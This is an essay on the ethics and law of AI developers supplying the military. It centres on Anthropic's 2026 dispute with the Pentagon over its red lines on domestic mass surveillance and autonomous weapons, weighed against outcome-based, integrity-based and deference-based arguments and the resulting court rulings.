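In April 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai about Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for which Google was supplying AI to identify objects in drone video. They wrote that "Google should not be in the business of war" and asked Pichai to cancel the project and publish a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Google later let the contract lapse.

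In their letter, the employees demanded total refusal. Their position resembles pacifism, which Nagel described as the absolutist position that creates no problems of interpretation, because it forbids all killing. The resemblance is only partial, since someone could sign the letter while believing that the country needs an army and that other companies should equip it. The employees also argued from results, saying that the project would damage Google's brand and its ability to recruit.

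Total refusal spares a company from having to distinguish good military uses from bad ones. The company still has to decide what counts as warfare technology, which is difficult when an army can use a general-purpose model to write travel policies. It also gives up the benefits of defensive work, including work that would save lives.

Anthropic took a position closer to the one Nagel defended, in which people may fight, even on a large scale, as long as they observe absolute limits. The company willingly supplied the Pentagon but kept two exceptions. Nagel admitted that this kind of position looks strange, because it allows terrible things in some circumstances and forbids them in others. Anthropic's critics see a similar oddity. Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues, in *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails*, write that the company's limits are stricter than its competitors'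 but "quite minimal". The limits presumably allow mass surveillance of people in other countries, and targeting systems that make human oversight difficult without being fully autonomous.

A short list of exceptions is easier to defend than a long one if each exception has a strong reason. Anthropic has two exceptions, and its reasons for them are quite different.

### The grounds of Anthropic's two lines

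In his statement of 26 February, Amodei wrote that "using these systems for mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values". He noted that American agencies can buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can automatically combine them into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, and do so for the whole population. He wrote that if such surveillance is legal, it is only because the law "has not yet caught up". An "any lawful use" clause therefore did not reassure him.

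A change in the law would affect these two reasons differently. If Congress prohibited mass surveillance, the Pentagon could not do it even under an "any lawful use" clause, and the red line would be almost redundant. If Congress instead authorised it after open debate, nobody could call the law outdated. Anthropic would then have only its appeal to democratic values, and it would be setting its own understanding of democracy against that of an elected legislature.

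The appeal to democratic values also helps explain why the line protects only Americans. A government that can watch all its own citizens can intimidate its opponents and the people who might vote for them, which threatens democracy in a way that watching foreigners does not. But if mass surveillance is wrong because it invades privacy, it should be just as wrong when done to foreigners.

Amodei did not object to fully autonomous weapons in principle. He wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense", and explained his refusal by saying that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He added that such weapons need oversight and guardrails that "don't exist today". Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, though he said the Pentagon had not accepted. The offer suggests that the company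 had no moral objection to the weapons themselves.

The weapons line therefore rests partly on weighing outcomes. Anthropic predicted that the weapons would kill the wrong people and banned them outright on that basis. If the prediction stopped being true, the reason for the ban would lapse. Models change quickly. On 7 April, less than six weeks after the statement, Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model that it made available for defensive cybersecurity. A model that is better at finding software flaws is not necessarily better at telling a soldier from a farmer, but the release shows how soon a judgement about "today" needs revisiting. Amodei named no error rate or test that would satisfy him, so neither the Pentagon nor the public could tell how close the ban was to ending.

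This contrast is somewhat less clear in the private negotiations. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei's emails to the Pentagon defended both lines by citing Claude's training and testing. On surveillance, he warned that the model might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". On 15 January he wrote that the proposals came from Anthropic's understanding of the models and did not second-guess the Pentagon's expertise. Yet the company also maintained that dropping the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". The technical argument may have been both sincere and more tactful, since a supplier can call its own product unreliable without telling the customer that his plans are wrong.

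In a brief to the federal appeals court in Washington on 16 March, 14 Catholic scholars supported both of Anthropic's refusals and gave the red line on weapons a firmer foundation than the company did (Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists, 2026). Their argument on weapons comes from the Catholic just-war tradition, which requires that force be proportionate to a legitimate military goal and that soldiers spare noncombatants. The scholars argue that a human being must judge both points in each particular case, and that such judgements take practical wisdom and are "not mere pattern matching". By definition, then, a fully autonomous weapon cannot meet these requirements. They oppose such a weapon even if it proves "perfectly reliable", and they describe their stance as more strident than Anthropic's.

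The theologians mention reliability only to show sympathy with Anthropic. They note that Waymo expects its driverless cars to be at least ten times safer than human drivers. If an autonomous weapon reached a similar standard and hit civilians a tenth as often as trained soldiers do, Anthropic's stated objection would be much weaker, perhaps gone, but the theologians' objection would be just as strong. They would have to accept the extra civilian deaths that come from keeping humans in charge, a serious consequence that the brief does not discuss.

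A defender of autonomous weapons could also reply that human judgement is still present, because the commander who sends the weapon to a certain place, against a certain enemy, has already considered whether the attack is proportionate and whether civilians are nearby. The theologians would have to answer that judging an area in advance differs from judging the person about to die. This is plausible in a town, where people come and go, but less obvious in the middle of an ocean, where a weapon might attack only warships.

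The theologians are less absolute about surveillance, since Catholic teaching does not treat privacy as an absolute right. They argue that private communication serves human relationships, and that a government which treats those relationships as data violates people's dignity. They also invoke subsidiarity, the principle that the smallest competent body, such as a family, town or state, should make decisions. Mass surveillance moves the power to monitor and judge people to a distant central authority. Subsidiarity would also count against centralised monitoring of foreigners, so this argument extends further than Anthropic's red line.

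The theologians also trace both of Anthropic's limits to Constitutional AI, its method of training models on written principles. This gives the company too much credit. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, notes that the limits in dispute were contractual and that Anthropic told Time magazine it would not necessarily train its military models on the same constitution.

### Where a prohibition gives way

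Few people who believe in red lines would keep one no matter how bad the consequences. Kant apparently would have, since he endorsed the saying that justice should be done though the world perish. Most modern defenders prefer threshold deontology, the view that a prohibition holds until keeping it would be catastrophic. In the usual philosophical example, the only way to find a hidden bomb is to torture an innocent person. With a threshold of 1,000 lives, the torture is wrong if the bomb would kill two people or even 500, but permissible if it would kill a million.

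A threshold of 1,000 seems no easier to justify than one of 900 or 2,000. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander considers thresholds, in the words of *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), "hopelessly ad hoc and arbitrary", added to save a theory from counterexamples that would otherwise refute it. He also found that a threshold seems to give people a reason to endanger a bystander. If the bomb threatens 999 people, torture is forbidden and they all die. If someone then pulls one more person into the danger zone, the total reaches 1,000, torture becomes permissible, and everyone in the zone survives.

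One response is to let the threshold vary with the seriousness of the wrong, so that it takes far more to justify torture than to justify a lie. This makes the view more plausible, but someone still has to choose a number for each threshold. It may also turn the theory into the outcome-weighing it was meant to replace, because a person who counts each death they cause as equal to 1,000 deaths they fail to prevent will reach much the same verdicts by adding up the deaths.

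Defenders can reply that a boundary can be real even if it is vague. Nobody can say exactly how many grains of sand make a heap, but two grains are not a heap and a million are. On this view, the threshold for torture lies somewhere in a wide band, and Alexander's puzzle comes from wrongly assuming that it has an exact position. This reply helps philosophers more than companies writing contracts. A developer and a military customer who agree that emergencies justify exceptions still need to settle what counts as an emergency, or at least who decides.

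Anthropic and the Pentagon ran into this problem when, by Emil Michael's account, the company proposed real-time calls for exceptions in December 2025. A pure side constraint would not allow such calls, so Anthropic was in effect proposing a threshold and making itself the judge of whether a case had reached it. That gave the Pentagon a stronger reason to object than the prohibition alone did. Setting the threshold beforehand would have been even harder for surveillance, because there is no common unit for comparing lives with the privacy of a whole population.

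Nagel thought an absolutist might sometimes have no choice but to do something terrible, but that even then the act would not be justified: "It does not become all right." A threshold deontologist, by contrast, considers the act permissible once the harm from refusing to do it passes the threshold.

### Trust in people who refuse

Red lines may also benefit those who hold them by making other people trust them more. Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett (2016), in *Inference of Trustworthiness from Intuitive Moral Judgments*, tested this in five studies. Participants read about people who had answered moral dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Some said pushing him was wrong, and others said it was right because it saved more lives. Participants rated those who said it was wrong as more moral and more trustworthy,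 preferred them as partners, and trusted them with more money in a game where any sum handed over grew and the partner decided how much to give back.

Everett and a large international team (2021), in *Moral Dilemmas and Trust in Leaders during a Global Health Crisis*, then studied trust in political leaders with 23,929 participants in 22 countries. The dilemmas came from the COVID-19 pandemic and included whether doctors should give scarce ventilators to younger patients first, and whether a country should keep its medicine or send it wherever it would do the most good. The team asked 17,591 participants how much they trusted leaders who took each position, and had 12,638 vote for a leader who would handle a charitable donation and could secretly keep part of it. On both measures, participants trusted leaders less if they were willing to sacrifice some people to save more, and trusted them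 more if they gave everyone's welfare equal weight, including foreigners'.

People seem to distrust those who would harm someone as a means to a good result, which supports a red line against such harm. The research does not suggest that people distrust concern for results in general, since leaders who wanted medicine to do the most good in the world gained trust. Anthropic's surveillance ban protects only Americans, so it might earn less trust abroad than a ban that protected everyone.

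The experiments provide little direct evidence about how people judge companies. Participants judged individuals, and in cases like the footbridge they knew exactly how many people each choice would save, which a developer never does. The individuals had nothing to sell, whereas a company that announces a red line has a commercial reason to look principled, so the public may trust its words less. Participants also reacted to a stated opinion, while a company's customers can see over several years whether it keeps its promise.

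The effect of a red line also depends on the audience. The Pentagon had worked with Anthropic under its restrictions, but after the company refused to drop the last two, officials said they could not trust it. According to the district court, by August trust was the government's only remaining concern about Anthropic that did not apply to every other AI developer.

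## The case for weighing outcomes

A developer that weighs outcomes rules nothing out in advance, so it may end up supplying something it wishes nobody had. No leading developer describes its whole policy this way, and Anthropic and OpenAI both say they have red lines. But when both companies explain why they supply the military, they cite almost only outcomes. They argue that democracies need capable AI to defend themselves, that a supplier can influence how the military uses its product, and that a less careful company would take the work if they refused.

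### Arming democracies

Anthropic, which rejected the Pentagon's terms, has also made the fullest argument for supplying the Pentagon. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei considered what might happen once AI amounts to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He feared that an autocracy with such AI, most likely China, could conquer other countries with autonomous weapons and repress its own people with surveillance and propaganda.

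He considered some reasons the danger might be smaller. Nuclear weapons might deter an attack, but powerful AI might find a way to locate nuclear submarines or blind the satellites that detect launches. Surveillance and propaganda might also let one country take over another with no clear moment to threaten a nuclear response. Defensive technology might keep pace, but he thought this would require AI as good as the attacker's. And because each generation of AI helps build the next, a country that fell behind might never catch up. So he supported arming democracies with AI, adding, "I simply don't think there is any other way".

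Amodei gave this as the reason Anthropic supplies defence and intelligence agencies, and he named Ukraine and Taiwan as especially urgent cases. By his account, Anthropic was the first leading AI developer to put its models on the US government's classified networks and the first to build custom models for national-security customers. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he predicted that AI would become the dominant source of military and economic power. He compared a war between a country with powerful AI and one three years behind to Second World War Marines fighting medieval swordsmen.

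He also thought that democracies could turn these tools on their own citizens, and compared them to an immune system, which protects the body but sometimes attacks it. His January essay called domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda illegitimate. It treated fully autonomous weapons as a harder case, and the later essay proposed rules for them, such as an off switch controlled by judges or a legal panel and a ban on domestic use. Anthropic's two contractual red lines cover autonomous weapons, which Amodei thinks a democracy may need, but not propaganda, which he thinks it should never use.

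The argument depends on a forecast about AI and on the armed country remaining a democracy, and Amodei concedes that safeguards are eroding in some democracies. It also shows only that somebody should supply democratic armies, not that any particular company must. If three competitors already supply the Pentagon, the country's defence does not depend on a fourth unless the fourth has a much better model. In February 2026 Anthropic could fairly claim to be such a company. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had accepted the Pentagon's terms, but that its model, Grok, was not a wholesale alternative to Claude.

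### A seat at the table

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on 27 February, hours after the government cut Anthropic off. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is close to Amodei's, that the American military "absolutely needs strong AI models" because potential adversaries are building AI into their own systems. The second is that OpenAI wanted to calm relations between the government and AI developers. It asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer and to try to settle the dispute with Anthropic. OpenAI also said that it had stayed out of classified work until then because it did not think its safeguards were ready. This is consistent with weighing outcomes, since whether the same contract does more good than harm may change from one year to the next.

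A company that supplies the military can influence how its models are used in ways that an outsider cannot. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government would let the company build its own "safety stack", a set of technical, policy and human controls between the model and its users. He also said that if the model refused a task, the government would not force the company to make it comply. OpenAI planned to have its own security-cleared engineers and safety researchers work alongside the users, and to join a Pentagon working group on new AI capabilities and privacy. However effective these terms prove, OpenAI could not have negotiated them if it had walked away.

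In NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*, a person familiar with a staff meeting described Altman as saying that the Pentagon would listen to OpenAI's expertise but did not want its opinion on whether a military action was a good idea. "You do not get to make operational decisions," he told staff. Working with the Pentagon therefore gives a developer some say in how the model works. The developer can warn that the model confuses two kinds of vehicle, and perhaps get the system changed, but it cannot object that a bombing campaign is a mistake. A developer whose main worry is the campaign gains little by taking part.

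Altman also used the replacement argument. He warned employees that xAI could tell the Pentagon "we'll do whatever you want", according to Tom's Guide's *Leaked transcript*. The deal drew enough backlash that he spent part of a weekend answering questions about it on X. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026) reported that he admitted the "optics don't look good". Someone who judges by results can accept bad optics if the results really are better.

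### George and the weapons laboratory

Philosophers debated the replacement argument long before AI products existed. The best-known example comes from *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), in which J. J. C. Smart defended utilitarianism and Bernard Williams attacked it. Williams imagined George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and would probably pursue the research more zealously. The older chemist is making the offer partly because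 this other man alarms him.

Williams thought a utilitarian would tell George to take the job and would find the answer obvious. If only results matter, George is as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does, an idea Williams called "negative responsibility". George could prevent some weapons research by taking the job and working slowly, so if he refused, he would be responsible for the extra progress the zealous man made in his place.

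Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) begins with a scientist who takes up weapons research, and examines the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway. Glover found the excuse embarrassing because it seems to apply equally to a hired killer or the chief torturer of the South African police, since someone will always be willing to take those jobs too. Yet he thought it very hard to refute for anyone who judges acts by their consequences, as he did.

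He rejected the obvious answer, which is to ask what would happen if everyone behaved that way. The result would be terrible if every scientist worked on chemical weapons, but that poorly describes what this scientist is doing, which is taking a job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take. If everyone in exactly that position did the same, the amount of weapons research would not change.

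Glover found a better answer in the side effects of taking the job. If the scientist refuses, he could look for more useful work elsewhere, which the person who takes the job instead might never have done. Accepting would make weapons research a little more respectable among colleagues who value his opinion, while refusing on principle would make it a little less so and let him campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job planning to work as slowly as he can without being dismissed, he will have to deceive people every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life.

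Some of these effects should be much larger for an AI developer. Williams thought George was too obscure for his choice to set a precedent. Glover likewise thought that most people's refusals go unnoticed, though a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal. A leading developer is in Russell's position, because its competitors, customers and engineers notice what it refuses.

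Glover paid special attention to what he called spirals, in which one person's act makes others more likely to do the same, and their acts influence still more people. When a few people lose faith in a currency and sell it, the price falls, and more people sell. Developers' limits on military use could unravel in the same way. Each company that drops a limit makes it harder for the others to keep theirs, while a conspicuous refusal might encourage others to hold firm. But Glover admitted that nobody can predict where a spiral will start or how fast it will go.

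He also dealt with a weaker excuse, that one's own contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. They feel guilty, so on the next raid each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has noticeably harmed any of them. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. The Pentagon buys from several developers at once and combines their models with other companies' software, so any developer could argue that its part is too small to matter. On Glover's principle, each is still responsible for its share of any harm.

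Glover thought, however, that the replacement argument succeeds when the side effects are too small to tip the balance. A scientist with no influence, a large family and no other prospects may then be right to take the job.

### The rule as a formula

A short formula shows which facts the decision depends on. Let S be the result of supplying a model with limits, R the result if the developer refuses and a rival supplies one without limits, and N the result if nobody supplies one. Let r be the chance that a rival steps in. A developer that refuses gets R with probability r and N the rest of the time, so it should supply if

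S > rR + (1 − r)N

Suppose the use is harmful, so the best result is for nobody to supply it, and suppose N is 0, S is −40 and R is −60. These numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. If r is 0.5, the expected result of refusing is −30, which is better than −40, so the developer should refuse. If r is 0.8, the expected result of refusing is −48, so the developer should supply. The two choices are equal when r is two thirds, so supplying is right only if the chance of replacement is higher than that.

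Now suppose that the limits erode. The customer asks for one exception, then another, and stops reporting how it uses the model, until S has fallen to −55. Supplying is now better only if r exceeds 55/60, or about 0.92. A developer that put the chance of replacement at 0.8 was right to sign on the original numbers, but would now do better not to supply, even though its rivals have not changed. It should therefore keep checking S as well as r for as long as the contract runs.

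The argument for arming democracies is a claim about N, the value of the outcome in which nobody supplies the military. If an army without AI would lose a war to an autocracy that has it, that outcome is a disaster too. If N is −50, while S (the developer supplies) stays at −40 and R (a replacement supplies) stays at −60, supplying is better than both alternatives, so the developer should do it whatever the chance of replacement. Amodei and someone who opposes all military AI could therefore agree about how every company will behave and still reach opposite conclusions, because they disagree about how dangerous it would be for democracies to go without military AI.

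The value of N also varies with the use. A democracy might be in serious danger without AI to defend its networks, but it would probably lose nothing by lacking a system to monitor its whole population. A single estimate for the whole Pentagon contract can hide this difference, because the benefits of defending networks would offset the harm of monitoring the population. A developer that uses the formula should apply it to each use separately wherever the customer will let it agree to some and refuse others.

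The chance of replacement, r, grows quickly with the number of rivals. If a single rival has a 50% chance of taking the contract, r is 0.5. If three rivals each have a 50% chance and decide independently, r is about 0.88, because all three refuse only one time in eight. But companies watch one another, so their decisions are unlikely to be independent. If a public refusal cuts each rival's chance of accepting to 30%, r falls to about 0.66, just below two thirds, and with S at −40 the developer should refuse. This is a numerical example of Glover's point about spirals, and it shows that treating r as fixed leaves out the effect of the refusal itself.

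Developers who accept the replacement argument can also make it true. Four developers might each prefer that nobody supplied a certain surveillance tool, but expect the other three to supply it. Each would then conclude that it should supply the tool first, with limits. All four would offer to sell something that none of them wanted to exist, even though none had miscalculated. They could avoid this only if they all refused together and trusted one another to keep refusing.

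A developer would have great difficulty finding the true values. It can learn something about r from how its rivals have behaved. S is harder to estimate, because the developer often cannot see what the customer does and has a financial interest in the answer. R is complicated because a rival's model may be worse, as Grok apparently was, and a worse model might make a surveillance programme less effective but a targeting system more dangerous. The prospect of being replaced by a worse supplier is therefore a reason to refuse some uses and accept others.

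### Integrity

The formula treats harm the same way no matter who does it, though the −40 would be partly the developer's own doing and the −60 would be a rival's. Williams objected to this because he thought that each person is specially responsible for what he does, as opposed to what other people do, and that utilitarians cannot make sense of this idea.

Williams's argument starts from the projects that people build their lives around, such as a cause, a career or, in George's case, opposition to chemical and biological warfare. A utilitarian has to treat such a commitment as one satisfaction among many, and give it up whenever doing so would produce more satisfaction overall. That total depends on what everyone else intends to do, so George would have to abandon the conviction he takes most seriously because a stranger is eager to work on nerve gas. Williams called this an attack on George's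 integrity in the most literal sense, because George's actions would no longer come from his own convictions. Williams concluded that the utilitarian answer is wrong in George's case.

The obvious fix is to give extra weight to harm the developer itself does. If it counts that harm one and a half times, the −40 becomes −60, as bad as the rival's result, and no chance of replacement could justify supplying. But Williams argued that once George treats his own revulsion as a quantity to add to the sum, he has already stopped seeing it as a judgement that the work is wrong, so Williams was not asking for extra weight.

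Williams thought that outcomes could sometimes outweigh integrity. His other example is Jim, a botanist who wanders into a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to free the others if Jim shoots one, and the villagers beg him to accept. In the formula, S is −1, R is −20 and N is 0, so Jim should shoot if the chance that the soldiers would otherwise kill all twenty is above 5%, and they are practically certain to do so. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right here, though not obviously so. He also insisted that if Jim refuses, the soldiers still do the killing. The captain would be lying if he said that Jim had left him no alternative, and so would a rival developer that blamed its surveillance contract on the company that had turned the work down.

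Military AI includes both kinds of case. Ukrainians who want to stop missiles are in something like the villagers' position, since they are real people under threat asking for help. A programme to monitor a population looks more like George's laboratory.

Glover replied to Williams that people revise their moral feelings all the time without losing their sense of who they are. Someone who feels disgust at experiments on animals may decide, after thinking about what medicine gains from them, that the first reaction was exaggerated. People also cannot easily tell which of their feelings are moral ones. An atheist brought up to go to church may feel guilty for staying in bed on a Sunday, and is right to ignore the guilt.

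Glover also distrusted refusal as a policy. In his Nobel lecture, the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn said that a brave person takes no part in a lie, even if the lie comes to rule the world. Glover admired Solzhenitsyn but doubted this principle, because other people may suffer when one person keeps clean hands. He recalled a story from Dostoevsky in which an angel uses an onion, the one thing a wicked old woman ever gave away, to pull her out of a lake of fire. When other sinners grab hold, she kicks them off, shouting that it is her onion, and it breaks. Glover would think well of a Jim who could not bring himself to shoot, though he would still believe that Jim chose wrongly. But a Jim who explained that he had read Williams and was preserving his integrity, even though nineteen more people would die, would remind Glover of the woman with the onion.

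The story is unfair to George, who is not kicking anyone into a fire. Williams had also already replied that accusing someone of squeamishness only persuades people who are halfway to being utilitarians. The dispute continues, and Nikhil Venkatesh, whose doctoral thesis defends utilitarianism against Williams, notes that philosophers have interpreted the integrity objection in many ways.

Companies can use the integrity objection only in part. George wants to abolish the weapons he would be working on, and the Google employees who protested against Project Maven were in much the same position. Anthropic was not, because Amodei wants democracies to have military AI. The company could appeal to integrity only over its two exceptions, as it did when it told the Pentagon that dropping them would erode its founding purpose. If that purpose is to reduce the harm that AI does, a refusal that led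 to greater harm would also erode it.

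## The case for leaving the choice to elected government

Bernard Williams and Jonathan Glover disagreed about whether George should take the job at the weapons laboratory, but both assumed that the choice was his. Some people reject that assumption when a company is choosing and its customer is a democratic state. They think a developer should neither draw red lines nor weigh the results of each use, because both are the job of elected leaders and the officials who answer to them. In their view, the developer should build a model that works, be honest about its faults, and let the military use it for anything the law allows.

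### Weber's official

In the lecture that set out his two ethics, Weber also described the civil servant, who follows neither at work. A civil servant who thinks an order is wrong should say so. If the superior insists, the civil servant's honour lies in carrying out the order conscientiously, "exactly as if the order agreed with his own conviction". Weber regarded this as moral self-denial of the highest kind, and he thought the state would fall apart without it.

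An official's obedience is honourable only because someone else answers for the order. Weber held that a political leader, by contrast, is personally responsible for what he does and cannot refuse that responsibility or pass it on. For this reason he thought conscientious officials made bad leaders, and he complained that Germany had repeatedly put them in charge. The official's deference differs from the excuse of Weber's syndicalist, who blames the world for whatever follows, because the official leaves the responsibility with a particular person whose job is to bear it.

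By this standard, Anthropic behaved properly until late February 2026. Amodei had explained in a series of emails why he thought Claude was unfit for two uses. Hegseth heard the objections in person, called them understandable, and still insisted. An official in Anthropic's position would then have complied, and Hegseth would have been responsible for any harm.

But a contractor's duties differ from an official's. An official accepts the state's discipline in return for a salary and a secure post. A company makes an offer that the state can accept or reject, and once it signs, it owes what the contract requires. The terms on which the Pentagon used Claude had always included the two prohibitions, so when Hegseth demanded their removal, Anthropic was refusing new terms rather than disobeying an order under the existing ones.

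Weber thought the modern state began when princes took the means of war and administration away from the people who had owned them privately. A medieval vassal brought his own equipment and provisions to a war, so his lord had to bargain with him, whereas a modern officer fights with weapons the state owns. A developer that owns its model and licenses it on conditions looks more like the vassal than the officer. This weakens the claim that the developer owes an official's obedience, but it also gives the Pentagon a reason to worry, since a state that has spent centuries gaining control of its weapons will not welcome a new one whose owner sets conditions on its use.

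American law places contractors somewhere between citizens and officials. When a public employee claims that the government punished protected speech, courts use the test from Pickering v. Board of Education (1968), which weighs the employee's interest in speaking against the government's interest in running its services. In 1996 the Supreme Court extended a version of the test to contractors. Rita Lin, the federal district judge in California who ruled on Anthropic's lawsuit in August, held that the test did not apply, and that the government would lose even if it did.

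### The objection to a company veto

Even if the developer is not treated as an official, the case for deference can rest on the claim that a private company should not have power over a democracy's military. When Hegseth announced on 27 February that he would exclude Anthropic, he accused the company of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". In April, after an early court victory, acting attorney general Todd Blanche likewise wrote that "military authority and operational control belong to the Commander-in-Chief" and the department, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

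Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, developed the argument in a brief supporting the government and, after Lin's decision, summarised it in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He holds that decisions about war belong to officials who are accountable for them. He argues that a supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses" leaves commanders unsure whether a tool they depend on will be available when they need it. He says companies may still criticise the government and decline its business, and he agrees with Lin that courts should review national security claims.

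The main argument for leaving the choice to elected government is accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a secretary of defence, cut his budget or impeach him, but nobody outside Anthropic can remove Amodei for setting the wrong limits on military use. Officials also know things a developer does not, such as what an enemy is planning and what other weapons are available, and they have to answer for soldiers who die because they lacked a tool.

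Companies' restrictions also add up, because the Pentagon combines products from many suppliers in systems such as Maven. If five suppliers each prohibited two different uses, a commander using the combined system would have to observe ten prohibitions, none of which a legislature had debated. Hegseth's January memorandum dealt with this by requiring the same "any lawful use" language in every AI contract. Officers would then have only one set of limits to learn.

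A defender of deference can also ask Anthropic's supporters to imagine a company whose limits they dislike. Suppose the owner of a leading model has large investments in China and forbids its use in planning the defence of Taiwan. The owner might sincerely believe that the ban makes war less likely. People who think the Pentagon should accept Anthropic's terms because companies have a right to set them would have to say that it should accept this ban too. If they reply that Anthropic's limits are better, they make the Pentagon's obligations depend on their own opinion of the limits, and elections exist partly to settle such disagreements.

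The easiest reply is that the Pentagon can reject either company's terms and buy from someone else. A company's refusal becomes a veto only if the customer has no other supplier. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors, which undercuts Hegseth's complaint about a veto. In February the alternatives were weaker than he implied, because Claude was already in use on classified networks and replacing it would take months. By September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other models. Anthropic's refusal had caused delay and expense, but the military could still do what it wanted.

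Amodei accepted most of the principle in his February statement, and added that Anthropic had never tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner". If both sides agree on a general limit in advance, the officers in charge still run each operation. But a company that approved operations one by one, as the disputed real-time calls might have required, would be sharing command.

### What "lawful" leaves open

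A developer that accepts any lawful use relies on the law to exclude the worst uses. Amodei objected that surveillance law lags behind AI. A defender of deference to elected government can answer that Congress should update the law, and that a company that fills the gap with its own rules is legislating for people who never elected it. This is a good answer about who should finally decide, but it does not settle what happens until Congress acts, while the Pentagon's own lawyers judge what the law allows and the public cannot see the results.

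Officials have been wrong before about what the law allows. In 2006 a secret court began approving the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records, under a broad reading of a law that Congress had passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The public learned of the programme in 2013 through a leak. Two years later a federal appeals court held that Congress had never authorised it, and Congress replaced it with a narrower system. An "any lawful use" clause would have covered the programme for as long as the government's reading prevailed. The episode also gives some support to leaving the choice to elected government, because legislators eventually corrected the mistake, though they could do so only after the leak.

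The branches of an elected government can also disagree. Hegseth, not Congress, wrote the "any lawful use" rule, in a memorandum that a later secretary could withdraw. He answers to an elected president, so the rule has some democratic authority, but less than a statute passed after public debate. A company that argues with the Pentagon over a contract is resisting one branch, and it may believe that another would take its side.

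Lawful conduct can still be wrong. Suppose a developer's tests show that its model often mistakes ambulances for military trucks. An officer who attacks an ambulance in good faith on the model's advice may have committed no crime, and the contract may permit the use. But the developer knew about the fault and the officer did not. Even Weber's official would have a duty to warn the Pentagon. If the Pentagon used the model anyway, the official would have to carry on, but a company could stop selling it. The official must obey because the state could not function if every clerk acted on private judgement, and that reason does not apply to a supplier the state can replace.

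The argument from accountability also assumes a government that deserves deference. Nobody who makes it thinks that an American developer should allow a dictatorship every use that the dictatorship's laws permit. A developer therefore has to judge whether a customer's officials are really accountable, and whether the courts, the press and the legislature can find out what the military is doing. Deference was supposed to spare it some of these questions. Even in a democracy, secrecy weakens accountability, since voters cannot punish officials for misuse they never hear about. Still, voters can at least remove the officials in charge, and they have no such power over a company's directors.

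If officials should decide how the military fights, then Anthropic should not control operations, but it does not follow that Anthropic has to supply the tools for every operation they choose. A printer who declines to produce the army's recruitment posters has not taken over recruitment. Congress can compel production in some circumstances. If Hegseth had invoked the Defense Production Act, as he threatened to, Anthropic would have faced a legal order that it could obey or challenge in court, which would have moved the company closer to the position of Weber's official. Instead Hegseth chose to exclude it, and Anthropic sued.

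### Two designations, two rulings

On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled on three government actions: Trump's order that all agencies stop using Anthropic's products, Hegseth's post forbidding military contractors to do business with the company, and his designation of it as a supply-chain risk under the older of the two statutes he relied on. She began by conceding that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice" and that courts owe it deference on weighty matters of national security. She objected to what the government had done beyond choosing another vendor.

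She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its criticism. She thought officials had wanted to make "a public example" of the company for its "arrogance". The government's whole rationale was in Michael's four-page memorandum, which he wrote after two of the three actions. She also thought the Pentagon's behaviour did not fit a real fear of sabotage. Immediately after the three actions it kept negotiating, telling Anthropic "we are very close here", and by August the government was discussing sensitive work with Mythos. In court the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

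Lin also held that the government had punished Anthropic without a fair hearing, and that Hegseth had no legal authority to order contractors to boycott the company. She found that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. She rejected a separation-of-powers claim and some claims against agencies that had done little or nothing.

The definition matters because Congress wrote it with spies in mind. Just Security, a law and policy site, quotes the older statute, Section 3252, which concerns only what "an adversary" may do. According to Lawfare, another legal publication, Congress passed it in 2011 after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into the Pentagon's classified networks. An American company that openly states its terms is an odd fit for such a law. Lawfare also says the government needs no extraordinary powers to drop a supplier,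 which is close to Lin's distinction.

The other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, exclusive power to review it. In April three of the court's judges refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, they weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. On 25 September the same judges ruled 2 to 1 for the government in No. 26-1049. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined him.

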